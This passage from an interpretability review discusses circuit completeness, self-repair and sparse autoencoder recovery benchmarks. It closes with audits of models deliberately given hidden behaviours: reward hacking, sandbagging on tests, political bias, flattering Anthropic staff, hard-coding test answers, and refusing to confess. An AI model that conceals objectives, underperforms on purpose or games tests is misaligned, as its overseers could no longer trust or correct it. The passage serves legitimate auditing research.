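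They also traced the Dallas question in a chat version of the same model. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, and changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The agreement between two models and two methods is good evidence for the intermediate step, although the researchers knew which groups to look for.

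Avoiding dictionary error makes the graph harder to read. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their account covers 23 neurons, only 9% of those the method selected, and they also excluded 12 neurons by hand. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a label that fits a neuron's role in one question may not fit it elsewhere. The method still fixes attention patterns when it calculates contributions, so it does not explain why information moved between tokens.

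### Why completeness is hard to check

Removing a whole circuit is a weaker test than the original one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the definitions that Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of a circuit for identifying indirect objects. A circuit C is faithful if its output on its own is close to the output of the full model M. It is complete if the two outputs remain close when a researcher removes the same components from both. For any set K of the circuit's components, the incompleteness is

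D(C without K, M without K)

where D measures the difference between the outputs. If the model can still do the task without K and the circuit can't, the circuit must lack something that the model uses when K is missing.

Establishing completeness would require testing every subset K of the circuit's components. A circuit with n components has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 components and about 10⁶⁰ for 200 neurons. Researchers can therefore test only a sample, and a random sample can easily miss a gap.

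For example, suppose a circuit needs all 20 of its components, while the model needs all but component A, for which it has a backup that the circuit omits. Removing A alone stops the circuit but not the model. Removing A with any other component stops both, so their outputs match. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible sets of components to remove reveals the missing backup, and a thousand random sets would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Removing components one at a time would find this gap, but would miss one that appears only when two components are removed together.

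Because of this sampling problem, Chen and colleagues follow other recent work and measure how much the model's performance falls when they remove the whole circuit. This requires only one removal, but it would also miss the backup for A. The model would fail because it had lost the other 19 components, so the circuit would look complete.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backups of this kind behave like an OR gate, which is on if at least one of its inputs is on. Chen and colleagues compare OR gates with AND gates, which need all their inputs, and ADDER gates, which add their inputs. They also compare noising, which starts with a normal run and disrupts a component, with denoising, which starts with a disrupted run and restores a component. The table gives the output of a gate with two inputs, each worth 1.

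| Gate | Normal run | Disrupt one input | Disrupt both | Restore one input after disrupting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Disrupting only one input of an OR gate has no effect, so a researcher who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither input matters. Restoring only one input has a full effect, so testing each this way reveals both. For an AND gate, disrupting only one input has a full effect, while restoring only one has none. Either experiment reveals both inputs of an ADDER gate.

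Most methods for finding circuits use noising, and what they find at an OR gate depends on how they search. A method that scores every connection separately in the intact model would discard both inputs. A greedy search, which removes connections one at a time, would discard the first input it tests because removing it has no effect, then keep the second because the gate now depends on it. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and a different search order might keep the other input.

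A preference for small circuits makes this worse. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains only one input from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness, measured by removing the whole circuit, contains only one input from each AND gate, so both circuits omit parts that the model uses.

Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising experiments and comparing the results. If only noising finds a connection, they assign it to an AND gate. If only denoising finds it, they assign it to an OR gate, and if both do, to an ADDER gate. Running both adds little computation. But components of a real network have graded effects, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off for each experiment. If one cut-off is stricter than the other, some ADDER gates will look like AND or OR gates. Chen and colleagues provide a score to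 detect this mismatch. They report that, in language models, OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths for different functions that are both necessary.

A related limitation of attribution graphs is that they show which inputs contribute to a latent but not whether one input could replace another. Suppose two latents each contribute 1 to the score of a third. If the third latent's threshold is 0.5, either input is enough to keep it active, but if the threshold is 1.5, it needs both. The graph has the same two edges in each case.

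### Self-repair

In an OR gate, both inputs are active before any intervention. A model can also compensate for damage with a component that was inactive or doing something else in the normal run. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect when one attention head takes over from another.

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change between roughly 3% and 10% of Haiku's attention heads to stop it from copying the name. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed. They attribute the difference to some later heads that normally do not attend to "Sally" but begin to do so when earlier heads stop. This evidence is suggestive, since it comes from one prompt and they left a fuller study for future work.

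Self-repair makes a component look less important than it was in the original run. Even if the model answers correctly without it, the component may have produced the answer when it was present. Ameisen and colleagues avoid some of this problem by keeping attention patterns fixed during their interventions, which stops other heads from compensating. The results show more clearly what the component contributed, but may overstate how much the model's behaviour would change if all its heads could respond.

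A recording of the normal run is unlikely to reveal these backups. An attribution graph includes only active latents, and a head that takes over after an intervention may have no noticeable effect before it. To find such a head, a researcher has to damage the model and record it again.

### Different prompts and different circuits

The choice of prompts is another source of variation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare tokens. In their task, the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", and has to produce "D". They kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the model's training data. In a fifth condition, they sampled tokens according to their frequency.

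The study searched for circuits with ACDC, a greedy method that repeatedly removes the connections with the least effect. These connections run between attention heads and MLP layers, not between latents. Three independent runs for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five conditions produced 75 circuits. Circuits from different frequency bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Comparing only the lists of connections would suggest that the models process common and rare tokens differently.

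Tests of what the circuits do gave no reliable evidence for this. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between bands did not disrupt the task. Even separate runs on the same band produced different circuits that did the same thing, as one would expect if a greedy search chooses arbitrarily among redundant connections.

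The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer. In six models, removing components directly confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, and the tests for circuits found the difference. On the copying task, however, the tests could reliably detect only accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The tests could not detect specialisation among features within a head or MLP layer.

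The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose a circuit includes one connection from a head that feeds 40 later components. An edge-level test keeps only that connection, while a source-level test keeps all 40. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level tests raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. A high score from such a test may depend mostly on connections outside the circuit.

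A circuit can also match the model on average yet fail on individual prompts. Suppose the model prefers the correct answer by 4 logits on every prompt, and the baseline with nothing intact is 0. A circuit that prefers the correct answer by 8 logits on half the prompts and shows no preference on the rest also averages 4, so its faithfulness is exactly 1. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. If the model and the circuit are each right on 90% of prompts, they can disagree on 20% because their mistakes may fall on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the circuit that Wang and colleagues found failed systematically on some types of ordinary input.

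Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest making the circuit more stable by repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This reduces the effect of arbitrary choices, but it can also remove backup connections. If each search keeps one of two interchangeable connections, a majority of three runs will keep one and drop the other. If each search instead keeps one of three at random, there is a 22% chance that the three runs all keep different ones and the final circuit contains none of them.

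## Checking for omissions against known answers

Repeating a circuit search or retraining a dictionary can show where the results differ, but not what every run missed. To count omissions, a researcher needs to know the right answer in advance. Tests in which more of that answer is known are usually less like work on a large language model.

| Test | What researchers know | What they count | How far the result carries over |
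|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Every feature, and when it is active | Features with a matching latent | Shows how a method does under chosen conditions, which real models may not share |
| Board-game models | The state of the board at every move | Facts about the board with a matching latent | Comes from a trained network, but a small one with unusually dense activations |
| Labelled concepts | Which examples contain a listed concept | Concepts that latents detect | Applies to that model and that list, but not to concepts that nobody listed |
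| Planted behaviours | One behaviour that researchers trained into a model | Audits that identify it | Comes from large chat models, but other behaviours may be harder to find |

### Planted features

When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features in their synthetic data equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but the other three SAE designs recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, still explained about 67% of the variance, although only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the right number were active on average, so a poor choice of size or sparsity can't explain the failure. The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

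Training can also fail in ways that cannot be predicted from the loss. The "short" example showed that a dictionary can lower its loss by merging a specific feature with a general one, but training may not reach the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features. None recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged features as predicted. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a latent and its closest feature was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. These runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so recovery may still be possible under other settings.

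*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever has to be a dog. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

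A dictionary of this size can contain at most a quarter of the features, but the main recovery score does not count the rest as omissions. It pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the similarity over the 4,096 pairs, so 4,096 correct directions would score 1. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on this data, and their scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A score of 0.79 could mean that every latent points about 38 degrees away from its feature. It could also mean that three quarters of the latents are exactly right and the rest are random, because a random direction here has a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest feature.

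The latents were also imperfect detectors. In the best design, Matryoshka, they had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on labelled examples. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at recovery, apparently because they used the overlaps to fit the activations. This result gives some support to the simple encoder that Bricken and colleagues preferred, although ConSDL's more elaborate search did well on easier data.

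Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design has little hope on a real model if it fails on synthetic data in which every feature really is a direction. This is persuasive only if the synthetic data is otherwise no harder than real data. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly those features overlap and correlate, so some failures may occur because the synthetic data was made too difficult. Shi and colleagues caution against treating the published percentages as a common recovery rate, since the percentages come from different data, designs and matching rules.

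### Benchmark scores and recovery

Nobody can measure recovery directly on a real language model, so researchers compare SAE designs with indirect tests, many of them from a collection called SAEBench. Chanin built synthetic versions of three of these tests and checked whether dictionaries with better recovery got better scores:

- Sparse probing trains a probe to detect a concept from a few latents.
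- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to the probe for one class, and measures how much more this damages that probe than the probes for related classes.

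| Test | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |

Better dictionaries tended to get lower SCR scores when 500 latents were removed. A plausible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so the test also removes 499 others. Even with ten latents removed, a dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation of 0.60 is not reassuring either, because it rose to 0.71 when the test used features that were probably too rare for the dictionaries to contain.

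Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate too early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their recovery scores varied widely. An SAE can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score even when its directions are substantially wrong.

Chanin also followed several SAEs for a real model, Gemma 2 2B, through training. In tests that removed 500 latents, their SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if the dictionaries were getting worse. He then trained four similar Matryoshka designs from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. So the scores that separate dictionaries most clearly are often ones that can improve while recovery gets worse. The audit could not check automatic descriptions against known features, because synthetic features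 have no meaning to describe.

### Board games

For a network trained to play a board game, the rules determine the state of the board at every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used one chess model and one Othello model, both trained only to predict game records. The chess model learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Probes can read the board from the activations of both models, so the activations contain known information for a dictionary to recover.

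A chess board has 64 squares and there are 12 kinds of piece, which gives 768 combinations, such as a white knight on f3. Pawns never stand on the first or last rank, so 32 of these can't occur. A researcher could test the remaining 736 and count how many have a latent that is active when that piece is on that square and inactive otherwise. Unlike a list of concepts for a language model, this list covers every arrangement of pieces.

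The list still has to describe the board the way the model represents it. Suppose an Othello model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. Because the players usually take turns, a latent for "the mover's disc is on this square" would agree with "a black disc is on this square" only about half the time when the square is occupied. A researcher who tested only for black and white would count an omission, even though the dictionary had a latent for what the model tracks.

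These tests date from 2024, and their results are hard to apply to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model needed far more active latents than language models do. In its later MLP layers, the number was close to 128, the dimension of the activations. The model has to track the whole board, whereas most of what a language model knows is irrelevant to any one token. SAEs rely on few features being active at once, so a board-game test may exaggerate how much they miss in language models. A good score on a few hundred board facts also would not show that a dictionary covers millions of rare concepts.

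### Labelled concepts

For language models, researchers can start with text that people have labelled. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* uses 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. It compares probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes on latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries. If only the activation probes can detect a concept, the dictionary has not isolated information that the activations contain.

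The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, so this test was more lenient than looking for a single matching latent. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from a list that also included SAE probes. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels.

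Probes on single latents do worse than probes on small groups of latents. In Chanin's audit, probes on the best latent of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B averaged 76.3% accuracy across the 113 datasets, and probes on five latents averaged 80.0%. Single latents also did worse than small groups in Google DeepMind's 2025 test on harmful requests.

A probe can do poorly even when the dictionary contains the concept, because the method for choosing latents may also select irrelevant ones. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether an English sentence mentions a living room. The eight latents with the largest difference between the two classes included one that responded to living rooms and another that responded to materials for scientific experiments. On text in another language, a probe on the living-room latent alone did slightly better than a probe on all eight.

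Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests use the wrong task. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be less effective when researchers already know the concept, but argues that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts. An SAE might, for example, reveal a bias that an auditor had no reason to train a probe for.

This is a good reason not to judge SAEs only by how well they support probes, but it makes omissions more important. A researcher can test a concept she finds in a dictionary on new examples, but nothing alerts her to a concept that is missing. Results on known concepts therefore still matter for discovery, because a dictionary that isolates many known concepts badly is unlikely to isolate all the unknown ones well.

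### Counting matched classes

Given a long list of labelled classes, researchers can count how many a dictionary covers. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) does this for Earth embeddings, which summarise a year of satellite data in one vector for each 10-metre pixel of land. Published maps assign the pixels to classes such as "cropland", and 159 classes occurred often enough to test.

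For a latent j and a class c, let A(j, c) be the probability that the latent is more active on a random pixel from the class than on a random pixel outside it, with a tie counting as half. A latent unrelated to the class has a value of 0.5. The researchers replace A with 1 − A if that is larger, so a latent can also mark a class by being silent on it. They then count the classes for which at least one latent reaches a threshold τ:

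coverage = number of classes c with maxⱼ max(A(j, c), 1 − A(j, c)) ≥ τ

The table gives the results for AlphaEarth, whose embeddings have 64 coordinates. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per pixel.

| Representation | Classes matched, τ = 0.60 | Classes matched, τ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 151 | 147 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
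| SAE with a frozen random decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

The raw coordinates matched more classes than any SAE. This comparison is fair only because Benson and colleagues used the same rule for every row. If a different rule credited each coordinate or latent only with its best-matching class, the raw embedding could match at most 64 classes, because it has 64 coordinates, while an SAE with 1,024 latents could still match all 159. The SAEs would then seem to cover more even if they had found nothing that the raw coordinates missed.

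The count does not measure how specific a match is. When the researchers sorted the classes into 20 groups, the median raw coordinate matched 12 of them at the 0.65 threshold. By contrast, 88% of the working Matryoshka latents matched at most one group, and most matched none. The raw coordinates cover many classes partly because each one responds to many things.

The count also makes it difficult for a sparse latent to qualify. If a latent is active on a fraction a of a class and nowhere else, then

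A = a + (1 − a) ÷ 2 = (1 + a) ÷ 2

so it has to be active on at least 20% of the class to reach 0.60. Suppose an SAE divides forests into ten equally common regional types and gives each its own latent. Every latent would be perfectly specific, but each would score only 0.55, so the count would treat forests as missing. An omission in this count can therefore mean either that the dictionary lacks a class or that it has split it.

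The untrained random dictionary matched 120 classes, more than the trained ReLU SAE. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise, but a high count alone is clearly weak evidence that training has found anything. The numbers apply to satellite data, not language. A study of concept recall in a language model would need the same comparisons with raw units and random dictionaries.

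### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a large model to misbehave in a particular way and ask auditors to find the behavior without telling them what it is. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues did this with human teams in 2025, using a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective (roughly, a goal of getting high scores rather than doing what its developers intended). Three of four teams found the objective, but this does not establish how much dictionaries contributed, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

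AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat each audit with different tools. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and use one other tool. It then makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour.

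With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped with some individual behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government had led it towards this behaviour. However, two of the tools that used only the model's outputs succeeded in 15 of 16.

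An audit with an SAE can fail even when the dictionary's output contains the relevant evidence. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that merely returned the expected answers to test cases. The auditing agent saw latents for the input and output formats of programming contests but did not work out what they meant. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

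The choice of inputs may explain other failures. The SAE tool uses activations from 50 generic prompts, which are unlikely to trigger a behaviour that depends on who is asking. One model with such a behaviour gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that used its internal activations helped the agent find this. Having the model write the user's messages did help, because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The SAE dictionary may also lack latents for features that appeared only when the researchers planted the behaviours, since Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released it for the ordinary Llama model.

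The success rates help to show what a failure to find anything would mean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit would find it with probability s if it existed. If audits never raise false alarms, the chance that the behaviour exists after a failed audit is

(1 − s) ÷ (2 − s)

With chat alone, s is 0.355 and the chance falls from 50% to 39%. With the best tool, it falls to 30%. Audits of the hardest type of model in AuditBench succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across tools, which would lower the chance only to 44%.

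Repeating the audit helps less than it seems, because success depends heavily on the behaviour. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen only 11% of the time. With chat alone, however, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 audits, and at that rate five failures in a row would happen 72% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for can't tell which rate applies.

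These calculations probably overstate how well real audits would work. Sheshadri and colleagues used a classifier that was given the hidden behaviour and could pick out the one correct guess among ten, whereas a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. They also note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge in other ways.
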